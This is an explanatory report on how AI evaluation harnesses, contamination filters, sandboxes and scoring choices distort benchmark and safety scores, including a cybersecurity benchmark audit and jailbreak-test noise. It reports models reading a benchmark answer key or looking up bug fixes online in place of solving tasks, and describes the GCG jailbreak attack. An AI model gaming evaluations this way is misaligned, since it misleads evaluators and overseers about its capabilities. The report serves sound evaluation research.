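METR's list of spurious failures includes a sandbox that is accidentally more restrictive than intended. This is the opposite of the fault in the Claude incidents, and it is probably much harder to discover, because the only sign of a blocked connection is that the model fails, while an open one can leave traces on other people's systems.

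Under the new policy, Anthropic committed, at minimum, to fine-tuning models to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. This minimum concerns training, while the two techniques Anthropic had named concern prompting. For prompting and scaffolding, Anthropic is expected to consider what a realistic attacker could add, which leaves more room for judgement. Anthropic also replaced its three-month testing schedule with a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training scale that accounts for efficiency gains) or six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. The company said the old schedule had pushed teams towards frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones.

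By 2026, elicitation in the cyber tests was very different. A single run could last more than a day, and Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released models. But the three models in the July disclosure still had their safety training, so they were not the "helpful-only" versions that the company sometimes uses in testing. Safety training could lower a capability score by making a model refuse tasks, although these runs show little sign of that.

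One accusation in the debate over the 2024 policy turned out to be wrong. The forum post had said that Anthropic's Claude 3 report misdescribed a danger threshold as a mere warning line. Another reader compared the documents and found that the policy's threshold was success on more than half of a broad class of tasks, while the report's warning line applied to five specific tasks. The post's author withdrew the accusation. The reader still thought the warning line was a bad one, and the arithmetic supports this. If the five tasks were a random sample from the class, a model that could do exactly half of the class would pass two or fewer of them half the time.

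### Filters that let test answers through

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, disclosed an early case of a contamination filter failing. Brown, Mann and colleagues had tried to remove any overlap between the training data and the benchmarks they planned to use, but a bug caused the filter to remove only some of the overlaps it had detected. Retraining the model would have cost too much.

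The researchers later estimated how much the overlap had affected the scores. They flagged every test item that shared a long run of words with the training data, then compared the model's score on the remaining, clean items with its score on the full test. Removing the flagged items made little difference on most benchmarks. For PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, they flagged 29% of the items, and the score on the clean ones was three percentage points lower. They marked that result with an asterisk and left out several benchmarks that overlapped almost completely with the training data. Leaked answers would normally raise a score, but the comparison can't measure the effect exactly because, as the researchers acknowledged, the clean items might be harder or easier than the flagged ones. The paper described the bug, so its account of the training data was accurate even though the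 filter had not worked as planned.

Contamination filters can miss test questions even when the filters have no bugs. According to its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic filtered the training data for exact copies of test items, close matches and canary strings. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's developers put in their files so that AI companies can exclude those files from training. Many questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, got past the filters because they had been reworded. Anthropic's staff became suspicious early in training, when the model made errors in its working that should have led to a wrong answer but then gave the right one. They searched the training data, found the reworded questions and advised readers to treat the AIME score with caution because it was probably too high.

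The filters had apparently done what Anthropic described, so the fault was in the procedure rather than in the report's description of it. The correction about ARC-AGI-1 in the same system card was more serious as a reporting matter, because Anthropic's statement about its training data had been false. A canary string would not have solved the AIME problem, because the original exam papers don't contain one and someone who rewords a competition question for a website has no reason to copy one.

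Canary strings also don't help when a model looks up the answers during the test. The evaluator then has to rely on the network settings, and in 2026 these failed in a test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the news site ComplexDiscovery, the US testing firm Frontier Security ran the model on benchmark software from the UK's AI Security Institute. The sandbox blocked most of the web, but an allowlist kept some sites open so that software packages could be maintained. One of these was GitHub, which hosted the benchmark. The model downloaded the benchmark's files and read the answer key instead of solving the task. Frontier found the problem and clarified on 8 August that the model had not had unrestricted internet access. Any marks the model earned by copying answers would make it look more capable than it was.

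Some evaluations make no attempt to stop models from looking up answers online. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software, many of which the software's developers have since fixed. In transcripts from the benchmark, NIST found that OpenAI's o3 had looked up newer versions of the code on GitHub, or installed them, and read the fix. NIST also cites tests by the evaluation company Scale AI, in which models' performance fell by about 15% when they lost access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. In Scale AI's paper, that drop applies only to the questions whose answers the models had found there, about 3% of the total, so the effect on an overall score would be far smaller.

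Closing such a route can make scores hard to compare between models. If an evaluator tests one model with access to the answers and its successor without it, the successor may score lower even if it is more capable. If the test measures a dangerous capability, the company could then wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen, when the lower score came from the change in network access.

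## Audits that compare written procedures with released code

When a benchmark's developers publish both a description of the test and the code that runs it, outsiders can compare the two without waiting for the developers to disclose a mistake. Berriche and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute made this comparison for eight cybersecurity benchmarks and published the results in September 2026.

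The team scored 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. Most are multiple choice, while others require the model to rate the severity of a software vulnerability or name the hacking group behind an attack. The team tested ten models: two commercial models (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four general models with downloadable weights (Gemma-4, Qwen3.6, Llama-3.3 and GPT-OSS) and four specialized cybersecurity models (Primus-Nemotron, Primus-Merged, Foundation-Sec and RedSage-Qwen3).

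### Two reconstructions of each benchmark

The team reconstructed each of the eight benchmarks twice, once from the paper and the README (the file that explains a code release) and once from the released code. They compared the two versions on nine settings per benchmark, for a total of 72 comparisons. They called a setting "matched" if the versions agreed, "undefined" if the documentation didn't give it, and "contradicted" if the documentation and the release didn't describe a single procedure that someone could run. A setting could be undefined even when the code specified it, because someone with only the paper would still have to guess.

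Only 28 settings matched. The other 44 (61%), the 36 undefined and 8 contradicted ones, could not be reproduced from the documentation alone. MMLU-CS, the computer security part of a general knowledge test, had one gap. RedSage-Bench and SecBench had eight each, and the other benchmarks had five or six. SecBench's release included questions but no prompt, scorer or code for running a model.

When neither the written procedure nor the released code specified a setting, the team chose one and recorded the choice in a ledger. It also recorded where it kept the released behaviour, repaired something that didn't work or imposed a common convention. Without such a record, an audit would leave some of its own settings unspecified, adding to the gaps it found.

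A mismatch between the paper and the released script shows only that they specify different tests. An auditor needs other evidence to determine which test produced the published score.

### The eight contradictions

The audit's "contradicted" label covers more than divergences between a report and its code:

| Benchmark and setting | The mismatch | Does documentation conflict with code? |
|---|---|---|
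| CyberMetric, prompt | The README and the script contain different prompts | Yes |
| CyberMetric, decoding | The paper gives sampling settings; the script sets none | Yes |
| CTI-Bench, scoring | The documentation describes exact matching; the scorer also credits related answers | Yes |
| AthenaBench, scoring | A constant in the scoring formula appears only in a configuration file | No, the paper leaves it out |
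| SECURE, decoding | The paper gives a temperature of 0.7; the release has no code for running a model | No, there is no code to compare |
| RedSage-Bench, chat formatting, decoding and output length (three settings) | Two released examples use different values | No, the code conflicts with itself |

By this stricter reading, three of the 72 settings diverge. Missing information was therefore a much more common problem than false information.

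The CTI-Bench case concerns attribution, in which the model reads about an attack and names the group responsible. Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *CTIBench*. The documentation describes exact matching, as Berriche and colleagues report, but the released scorer also gives credit for groups connected to the correct one. For example, Llama-3.3 answered "Transparent Tribe" when the correct answer was SideCopy. That is wrong under exact matching, but the scorer's lenient rule accepts it because the two groups are listed as related. Over all 50 questions, Llama-3.3 scored 44% under exact matching and 70% under the lenient rule. The released code can calculate both figures and marks neither as official, so a published CTI-Bench score departs from the documented procedure only if it is the lenient figure.

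### CyberMetric's two divergences

As described earlier, *CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024) reported sampling, but its released script effectively decodes greedily. Berriche and colleagues ran the same 500 questions both ways. Primus-Merged scored 17.2% with greedy decoding and 57.2% with the documented sampling. Of the 274 questions on which its marks changed, 237 went from wrong to right with sampling and 37 from right to wrong. Primus-Nemotron gained 11 points, and the other eight models' scores changed by three points or less.

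The 40-point gap seems to come more from the prompt than from decoding. The script's prompt, which differs from the one in the README, requires every answer to use the format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Four models did not follow this instruction as intended. Gemma-4 repeated the placeholder on 404 of the 500 questions, and Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490. Primus-Merged often continued the instructions instead of answering, but it did so less often when sampling, which is why the decoding rule affected its score so much. With a clearer instruction and the team's other standard settings, which include greedy decoding, the four models scored between 85% and 95%.

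Separate results in *RedSage* (2026), the paper that introduced RedSage-Bench and a family of cybersecurity models, support this explanation. RedSage's developers ran the same 500 CyberMetric questions with their own code, also using greedy decoding. Primus-Merged scored 83.8% and Foundation-Sec scored 83.0%, compared with 17.2% and 1.0% using CyberMetric's script.

CyberMetric's published scores probably came from sampling. Tihanyi and colleagues noted that a model's score could vary by three or four percentage points between runs, which would be surprising under greedy decoding. If so, the paper correctly describes the decoding used, and the mistake was releasing a script that doesn't reproduce it.

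The prompt may also have affected the published scores. In the original results, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored about 5% on all four versions of the test, while guessing among four options would earn about 25%. A score that low suggests that the harness couldn't parse most of the model's answers, although the paper doesn't give the cause.

### Settings that the documentation left out

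Three of the audit's most striking results come from unspecified fields. One involves *SecEval*, a test with more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Its script limits the model's output to five tokens, a limit that the audit found nowhere in the documentation. Five tokens should be enough for an answer of a few letters, but all 2,189 requests failed because the Azure service through which the team reached GPT-5.4 rejects any request with an output limit below 16 tokens.

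The script then saved the error messages as if they were the model's answers, and the extractor searched them for the letters A to D. A few of the letters it found happened to match the correct answers, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. The tight limit caused the requests to fail, but the harness should have stopped instead of scoring the error messages. This failure can't have affected SecEval's original results, because GPT-5.4 didn't exist when SecEval's developers tested their ten models.

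#### The RedSage-Bench stop sequence

Qwen3.6, the model mentioned earlier, returned empty outputs because generation stopped at a line break while it was still reasoning. It scored 0.0% under RedSage-Bench's released code for scoring generated text. After the team removed the stop sequence, allowed longer outputs and stripped out the reasoning before scoring, it scored 85.9%.

The stop sequence is unspecified, as it is for the other seven benchmarks. The team also used the code in a way that the benchmark's developers had avoided. According to *RedSage*, the developers switched reasoning off, "for fairness", in models that can run with or without it. Stopping at the first line break is much less likely to cause trouble when a model answers without reasoning first.

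The stop sequence probably played no part in the published multiple-choice scores. An appendix to *RedSage* describes log-probability scoring, in which the harness compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest. The model generates no text, so there is nothing for a stop sequence to cut off. The paper's main text is less clear, because it mentions matching generated text for instruction-tuned models, which are models trained to follow requests. The scores themselves help to settle the question. Three of these models appear in both the original paper and the audit:

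| Model | Published score | Audit, log-probability | Audit, generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primus-Merged | 73.9% | 73.8% | 79.0% |
| Foundation-Sec | 75.2% | 74.4% | 78.2% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 84.1% | 84.2% | 85.3% |

The published column is a simple average of the benchmark's five parts, to match the audit's method. All three published scores are within a point of the audit's log-probability scores and further from its generated-text scores. This is good evidence that the appendix describes what the developers ran. If the main text was meant to cover these scores too, it differs slightly from the procedure they ran, and comparing it with the code alone would not have settled this.

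#### The CTI-Bench denominator

Gemma-4 is the model from the earlier example that scored either 100% or 0.2% on a CTI-Bench task, depending on the denominator. The task asks for the standard code for a type of software flaw. The released scorer drops any answer without a readable code, but the documentation doesn't mention this rule. Of the model's 1,000 outputs, two had a readable code, both correct, 945 had text but no code, and 53 were empty.

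Dropping unreadable answers multiplies the score by the number of questions divided by the number of readable answers, here 1,000 / 2, or 500. Under the released rule, Gemma-4 comes first of the ten models, ahead of RedSage-Qwen3 at 78.0%, but Gemma-4 comes last if unreadable answers count as wrong.

The lower figure describes the run more accurately, but it is just as poor a measure of Gemma-4's knowledge. The model scored 70.9% with the team's standard prompt, settings and scorer. Changing the denominator can't recover answers that the model never gave in readable form. Publishing the number of readable answers beside the score would have warned readers about both figures.

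The documentation doesn't contradict the 100%, since "accuracy" could mean accuracy on readable answers. The denominator policy therefore counts as an unspecified field, even though it has a larger effect than any divergence the team found.

### Flawed rules that the code follows

Some of the audit's cases are better described as faithful faults, in which the code follows the described procedure but still gives a wrong result. The simplest is a wrong answer key. One RedSage-Bench question asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The key gives 60 bytes, but the internet standard defines the total as header plus data, so a harness that uses the key as described marks the correct answer, 52, as wrong.

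To find such errors, the team flagged 1,140 questions on which at least half of the models that gave a readable answer chose the same "wrong" one. An AI system checked 998 of them against authoritative sources and judged the key wrong in 238 cases and right in 653. Agreement among the models was therefore useful for choosing which questions to check, but it was often a bad reason to change the key. The 238 errors are weak evidence of how common wrong keys are overall, because the team checked only suspicious questions.

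A less obvious fault in SecEval is that its general instructions ask the model to select the correct "answers", while some questions are worded as if there were only one. On the 927 questions with several correct options, the eight models that gave readable answers picked a single letter 10% to 33% of the time. The code follows the documented rule, which gives no credit unless the whole set of letters is right.

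The audit classes the extraction rule for CTI-Bench's severity task as matched because the documentation and the code give the same rule. The harness is still inconsistent, because its prompt calls for a severity code on the last line, while its extractor takes the last such code anywhere in the response.

The looser rule is arguably better in this case. Primus-Merged gave one correct severity code and then continued with unrelated text. The looser rule found the code, but a strict reading of the last line would have found nothing. The two rules gave different results in 30.4% of the cases where at least one of them found a code, with rates of 96.5% for Primus-Merged and zero for GPT-5.4. The choice of extractor can therefore greatly lower some models' scores without affecting others.

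### What re-scoring can isolate

The audit's findings about denominators and extractors are its most secure because the team re-scored stored outputs. On RedSage-Bench, the same text from Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole output had to match the correct letter and 80.0% when only the beginning had to, so the scoring rule caused the entire difference.

After a change of prompt or decoding rule, a model's outputs can also differ for unrelated reasons. Sampling is random, and the company that hosts a model can alter it without changing its name. The 40-point change on CyberMetric is far too large to be noise. But Llama-3.3, GPT-OSS and RedSage-Qwen3 each lost two or three points when the team switched from greedy decoding to sampling, which is within the variation that Tihanyi and colleagues saw between runs. A single pair of runs can't show that the decoding rule caused those three losses.

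New outputs are also harder to interpret when several settings change together. Qwen3.6's 85.9-point gain on RedSage-Bench followed changes to the stop sequence, the length limit and the handling of its reasoning. In one place, Berriche and colleagues write that only the stop sequence differed between the two runs, but they record in their ledger that they also raised the length limit from 100 tokens to 2,048 in the same test. Removing the stop sequence alone might have raised the score much less, since the model could have run out of tokens while still reasoning.

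When the team couldn't run a controlled comparison, it estimated the damage from the gap between an affected model's score and the median score of the unaffected models. This assumes the affected model would otherwise have scored about the same as that median. For Foundation-Sec on CyberMetric, the estimate was 90.9 points. The model's score later rose by 84.2 points under the standard settings, so the estimate was reasonable but probably a little high.

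### How much the rankings changed

The team also built a common harness that standardized the nine settings as far as each benchmark allowed, then ranked the models again. Nine of the ten models, all except GPT-5.4, moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on all eight benchmarks, largely because it had often failed to answer in the required format.

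A Spearman correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between the original and standardized rankings was −0.47 on MMLU-CS, 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six.

The largest change was on MMLU-CS, which is surprising because it was the best documented of the eight benchmarks. The reversal isn't explained by the team's use of generated answers for its "original" ranking, where the official method uses log-probabilities. For the eight models with log-probability scores, the correlation between the official and standardized rankings is about −0.6.

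MMLU-CS had only one unspecified field, so standardizing it mostly meant replacing settings that its developers had documented and used. A large change in ranking is therefore evidence that the ranking depends on the settings, but it doesn't show that the original report was wrong.

Compared with the original ranking, all four specialist cybersecurity models fell by at least three places on MMLU-CS, and Primus-Nemotron fell from first to eighth. Someone using only the original ranking to choose a model might have concluded that specialist training had put Primus-Nemotron ahead of the best general models.

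The team drew 5,000 random resamples of the questions to check whether the changes could be due to the particular questions in each test. Every move of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the resamples. The team did not repeat the model runs, so the check does not account for variation in outputs between runs.

A further analysis separated the effects of new outputs and a new scorer. The new outputs changed the ranking more on five of the eight benchmarks. Re-scoring alone would have missed most of the change on those five, although it is the cleaner experiment.

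### Contestable choices in the common harness

Berriche and colleagues describe their harness as a diagnostic tool and don't present its scores as the correct ones. They identify four choices that other evaluators could reasonably make differently:

- GPT-5.4 acts as a judge that finds and marks each answer, in place of the benchmarks' own extractors.
- Unreadable answers count as wrong.
- Naming a related hacking group earns no credit.
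- Models generate their answers, even where log-probability scoring is available.

The choice between scoring generated answers and scoring log-probabilities favours some models over others. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when the released code read its generated answers and 86.6% when it used log-probabilities. Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% with generated answers and 59.2% with log-probabilities.

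Counting unreadable answers as wrong is also less simple than it sounds when a task measures the size of an error. AthenaBench compares the model's severity ratings with the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 10 and converts the average error into a percentage:

Score = 100 × max(0, 1 − average error / 7.7)

In an invented example, a model gives 75 readable answers to 100 questions, with an average error of 1. AthenaBench's released code drops the 25 unreadable answers and reports 87%. The team's harness gives each unreadable answer the maximum error of 10, which raises the average error to 3.25 and lowers the score to 58%. Giving each one a score of zero, as for a wrong answer, would produce 65%. The released rule is too generous, but the team's replacement is harsher than marking unreadable answers wrong. In the real data, the replacement lowered Gemma-4's score from 85.4% to zero.

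The choice of judge is less of a concern, although GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded more than 437,000 of the stored outputs and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 99.6% of them. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 points higher under its own grading than under Claude's. People also checked 120 especially difficult cases and found the judge was right in 113.

The results may not carry over to other kinds of test. Four of the benchmarks supply about 64% of the questions, and more than 95% of the questions on those four test recall of facts. No task requires an agent to break into a system or measures whether a model refuses a harmful request. The team chose cybersecurity partly because public databases make many of its answers easy to check. It expects that mechanical faults, such as bad token limits and stop sequences, may occur in other fields, but it didn't test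 this.

### The lack of a comparable audit for safety tests

No published audit appears to compare the documentation of refusal, jailbreak or agent-safety tests with their code. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.) The closest work is *Chasing Shadows*, by Evertz, Risse and colleagues, presented at a security conference in February 2026. *Chasing Shadows* reviewed 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences, 38 of which were about the security or safety of language models themselves.

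Fifteen researchers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, such as leaked test data or failure to identify the exact version of a model. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the reviewers found. But the reviewers appear to have worked from the papers' text, and one of their labels was "unclear from text". Reading the text can reveal an unspecified field, but finding a divergence requires looking at the code.

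Evertz and colleagues showed experimentally that one commonly omitted detail, exactly which model was tested, can change a safety result. Different versions of the same model resisted jailbreaks to different degrees, as did copies whose weights were stored at different numerical precisions. If a paper gives only the model's general name, a reader can't tell which of these results to expect.

Isolated reports also describe problems in individual safety tests. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reused a test of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. The test challenges the model's answer to see whether the model gives in. The original scorer looked for apologetic language, so it could count a model as sycophantic for apologising while sticking to its answer. The paper added a language model as a second judge to check whether the answer had changed.

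The researchers didn't say whether the test's written description called for a search for apologies. If it did, the scorer correctly implements a flawed procedure. If the description called for a check on whether the model changed its answer, the scorer doesn't follow it. The researchers ran the test from a public collection of re-implemented evaluations, so an auditor would have to compare the original paper, the original code and the collection's version.

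## Experiments that change the harness and hold the model fixed

The cybersecurity audit identified settings that the documentation omitted or contradicted. These gaps matter more when the score is more sensitive to the setting. The most direct way to measure that sensitivity is to run the same model on the same questions many times, changing only the harness. The audit did some of this when it re-ranked its ten models, and differences between harnesses caused a 2023 dispute over scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. More recent experiments have systematically varied the settings on tests of bias, truthfulness and refusal.

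### A grid of 612 results

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three open models from 2024 on five benchmarks. The models were Qwen-2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi-1.5 9B, where 7B means 7 billion parameters. TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs measure social bias, and ToxiGen covers hate speech without obvious slurs. XSTest measures whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon.

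The researchers varied four settings:

- The prompt template was a bare question, a question with an assigned role, a detailed multiple-choice instruction or a request to reason step by step.
- The decoding rule was greedy, sampling at temperature 0.3 or sampling at temperature 0.7.
- The prompt included zero, three or five worked examples.
- The harness either extracted an answer from generated text or compared the log-probabilities of the possible answers.

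There are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations for scoring generated text. Log-probability scoring involves no sampling, so it has only 4 × 3 = 12. Each model therefore has 48 configurations on each of four benchmarks, and 12 on the fifth, CrowS-Pairs, which works only with log-probabilities. Across three models, this gives 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 results. Each benchmark used the same 292 or 295 questions throughout, and every score under sampling is an average of five runs.

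Qwen's score on TruthfulQA ranged from 14.0% to 69.3%, depending on the configuration. Changing the scoring method alone moved it by up to 46.8 points.

### How often a comparison reverses

People often use safety scores to compare models, so Li and colleagues also measured how often a comparison changes direction. For models A and B, N+ is the number of configurations in which A scores higher, N− is the number in which B scores higher, and |C| is the total number of configurations, including ties. The flip rate is

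min(N+, N−) / |C|

Suppose A scores higher in 30 of 48 configurations, B scores higher in 16 and the models tie in two. The flip rate is 16 / 48, or about 0.33, so a third of the configurations contradict the majority result. Two evaluators who picked different configurations at random would reach opposite conclusions about 43% of the time (2 × 30 × 16 / (48 × 47)).

The rate can't exceed 0.5, which means an even split. A rate of zero means neither model ever overtakes the other, though they may sometimes tie. The rate doesn't measure the size of a lead, so a lead of one question counts as much as a lead of 40 points.

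The table gives the flip rate for whichever pair of models flipped most often, and how many of the six possible rankings of the three models appeared in the grid.

| Benchmark | Flip rate, all configurations | Generated text only | Log-probabilities only | Rankings reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 | 0.361 | 0 | 5 of 6 |
| BBQ | 0.438 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 4 of 6 |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 | 0.361 | 0.417 | 5 of 6 |
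| XSTest | 0.292 | 0.361 | 0.167 | 6 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 | – | 0.250 | 3 of 6 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could therefore produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the settings. However, a ranking counts as reached even if only one configuration produces it, and XSTest has the lowest flip rate of the four benchmarks that have 48 configurations. Only five rankings remain when configurations that sample at temperature 0.7 are excluded. Li and colleagues included that temperature as a stress test and don't present it as a standard setting. They also ranked tied models alphabetically, which could in principle add a ranking to the count.

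Mixing log-probability scoring with scoring of generated text, which may measure different things, explains part of the TruthfulQA result, since all 12 log-probability configurations there gave the same ranking. It doesn't explain the flips on ToxiGen or XSTest, where the flip rate is slightly higher with generated text alone than across the whole grid.

Chance is harder to rule out. With 295 questions, a score has a standard error of two to three points, and the models' average scores on XSTest were only four to nine points apart. Some of the flips are probably between models that were nearly tied. Li and colleagues repeated four TruthfulQA configurations on three subsets of the questions and found no reversals. But this is a weak check, because each subset contained 80% of the questions, so any two shared at least three-quarters of their contents.

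The researchers also compared how much the settings and the choice of model each contributed to the variation in scores. With generated text, the settings contributed more than the model on BBQ (35% versus 9%), ToxiGen and XSTest, but less on TruthfulQA. These shares depend heavily on which models were compared. Three models of very different ability would have made the model's share larger.

### Small models and compressed weights

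Li and colleagues obtained all 612 results from models compressed to four bits per weight so that they would run on consumer hardware. To see whether compression caused the instability, they repeated 54 of the tests with 16-bit weights. The median change was 1.7 points, and the ranking stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons. The largest change was 20.7 points, for Yi on XSTest. Compression therefore doesn't seem to explain the general pattern, although the check covered only two templates, with greedy decoding and no worked examples.

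Model size may matter more. The researchers ran the same narrow set of configurations on larger models from two of the families, Qwen-2.5 32B and Yi-1.5 34B. On XSTest, the gap between the best and worst configuration fell from 34.6 to 6.8 points for Qwen and from 13.9 to 2.0 for Yi. The gap narrowed similarly on ToxiGen. But on TruthfulQA, Qwen's gap grew from 49.4 to 63.1 points, and on BBQ it stayed at about 45. The instability on XSTest may be partly a weakness of small models, but on TruthfulQA and BBQ it persisted in both families. Even on XSTest, a narrower gap doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, because larger models may also score closer to one another.

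Li and colleagues acknowledge that two families are too few to establish a trend. Their study includes no commercial models, jailbreak tests or agents, so its flip rates can't be applied directly to the scores in a current system card.

### One configuration in three software packages

Most evaluators use an existing software package instead of writing their own harness. Li and colleagues therefore ran Qwen-2.5 7B in three popular packages with the same nominal configuration: 16-bit weights, greedy decoding, no worked examples and 300 questions.

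| Package | What it scored on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness, from EleutherAI | The likelihood of each full answer | 46.0% | Not available |
| HELM, from Stanford | The likelihood of each choice, with question and choices joined in one text | 61.7% | 91.0% |
| Inspect, from UK AISI | The likelihood of the letters A to D, which a separate key matched to the answers | 67.7% | 68.3% |

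The scores span 21.7 points across the three TruthfulQA runs and 22.7 points on BBQ, which only two packages offered. A report that gave the benchmark, the decoding rule and the number of examples would be accurate for all three TruthfulQA runs, so a reader could not tell which score to expect.

Li and colleagues decline to call this spread a "package effect", because the packages differed in several ways at once. As the table shows, the packages scored different things. The likelihood of a full answer depends on its length and wording as well as on whether the model treats it as true, while the letters are all equally short. The packages also formatted the chat differently, and each drew its own sample of 300 questions. Chance differences between the samples would rarely explain more than about eight points, so most of the spread must come from the software. To separate the causes within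 the software, someone would have to change the test definitions inside each package one element at a time.

### Noise in jailbreak tests

Jailbreak tests have more parts that can vary, because the harness usually has to run an attack as well as score the reply. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1 8B on 100 HarmBench requests using GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of text to add to a harmful request. They changed minor details, such as the chat template, the numerical precision of the weights and the filter that stops the attack from using special tokens.

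The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of the requests depending on the setup, though a careful researcher might have chosen any of these setups. Without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, success fell to 47%. With only 100 requests, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the drop without a system prompt is much too large to be chance.

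A single whitespace token made an even bigger difference than those minor details. Llama 2 begins each reply with this token. When Beyer and colleagues accounted for it, the attack succeeded on 91% of requests after 250 steps, compared with 63% when they left it out. The omission makes the model look safer than it is, and it is easy to miss because the token disappears when the software converts the output to readable text.

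Beyer and colleagues used two common judge models to score about 5.27 million outputs from 25 models under ten attacks. One judge was consistently stricter, but the gap between the two varied by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models. Because the gap was not constant, changing the judge could change which model appears safest.

One example comes from OpenAI's published results for its o1 model. Beyer and colleagues estimated from a chart that, under automated scoring, o1 resisted 87.5% of attacks in one public test and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted 78.9%, a statistically significant difference. Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's larger internal tests still supported its overall conclusion. Beyer and colleagues also concede that small, noisy tests can reveal large effects and let researchers try out ideas with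 few resources.

### Scaffolds and answer formats

In a joint exercise in late 2024, government institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same mathematics test on the same model and got different results, which they traced to output parsing and token limits. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes how the discrepancy led its author, who came from medicine, to borrow methods from clinical trials. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026, revised in October) reports the full study.

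Gringras registered his hypotheses and analysis plan publicly before collecting the data. He tested six commercial and open models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on BBQ, TruthfulQA, a set of over-refusal questions and a sycophancy test. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first one's answer.
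- Map-reduce splits a question into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the results.

Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded responses came from runs that had not followed the protocol. For 2,000 of them, the service had supplied Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, and for 66 the stored prompt belonged to a different question.

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the overall safety score by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had registered as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

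Part of the map-reduce loss came from a change in the test itself. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options. Gringras traced the calls and found signs of options in at most 4% of the sub-questions at any position. When he restored the options in a sample of 200 questions, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, but Llama 4 recovered none. An evaluator who reported this only as a multiple-choice test would have described the model's input incompletely.

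This led Gringras to compare answer formats directly. He gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form:

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisting the user's view) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

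The format also changed which model resisted sycophancy most often, from GPT-5.2 in multiple-choice form to Opus 4.6 in open-ended form. But the scoring method changed with the format and may have contributed to these differences. Code extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. A judge that was lenient on every test would have raised the MMLU score too, and that score fell. However, each test had its own judging instructions, so the judge could have been lenient on some tests and strict on others.

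The format results are also less settled than the original post suggested. The post reported a 16.2-point difference between multiple-choice and open-ended scores on BBQ. The revised paper reports 4.8 points, and only the multiple-choice score changed. The post presented the format study as confirmatory. Gringras now calls it exploratory because he designed it after seeing the scaffold results, although he fixed the design before collecting the new data.

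#### The predictions that failed

Gringras expected scaffolds not to affect TruthfulQA scores, but map-reduce cut them from 83.5% to 64.2%. He expected safety to decline gradually as scaffolds became more complex. Instead, scores stayed almost level until map-reduce and then dropped. He also predicted that the multi-agent scaffold would make models refuse more harmless requests, but the rise from 30.9% to 32.0% was not statistically significant. His prediction that scaffolds would produce more "unknown" answers on BBQ held for the multi-agent scaffold but not for ReAct. The multi-agent scaffold reduced sycophancy, as he had predicted, by 2.1 points.

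Scoring errors almost added some false findings. A faulty extractor produced a spurious 48-point gap on one test, and Gringras caught it by reading the raw responses beside their scores. An early version of the paper also identified refusals by keyword, although the registered plan specified a language model as judge. Gringras compared the two methods and found that keyword matching would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

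Gringras built the harness mainly with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. When Opus was excluded from the analysis, map-reduce still lowered safety, by 5.6 points. An independent replication with a harness built using another model would be a stronger check.

### When sensitivity becomes divergence

Most of the alternatives in these experiments are legitimate choices, such as a short prompt or a temperature of 0.3. A wide spread of scores or a high flip rate therefore shows that a test is sensitive to these choices, but it is no evidence that any published score came from a different procedure than the one reported.

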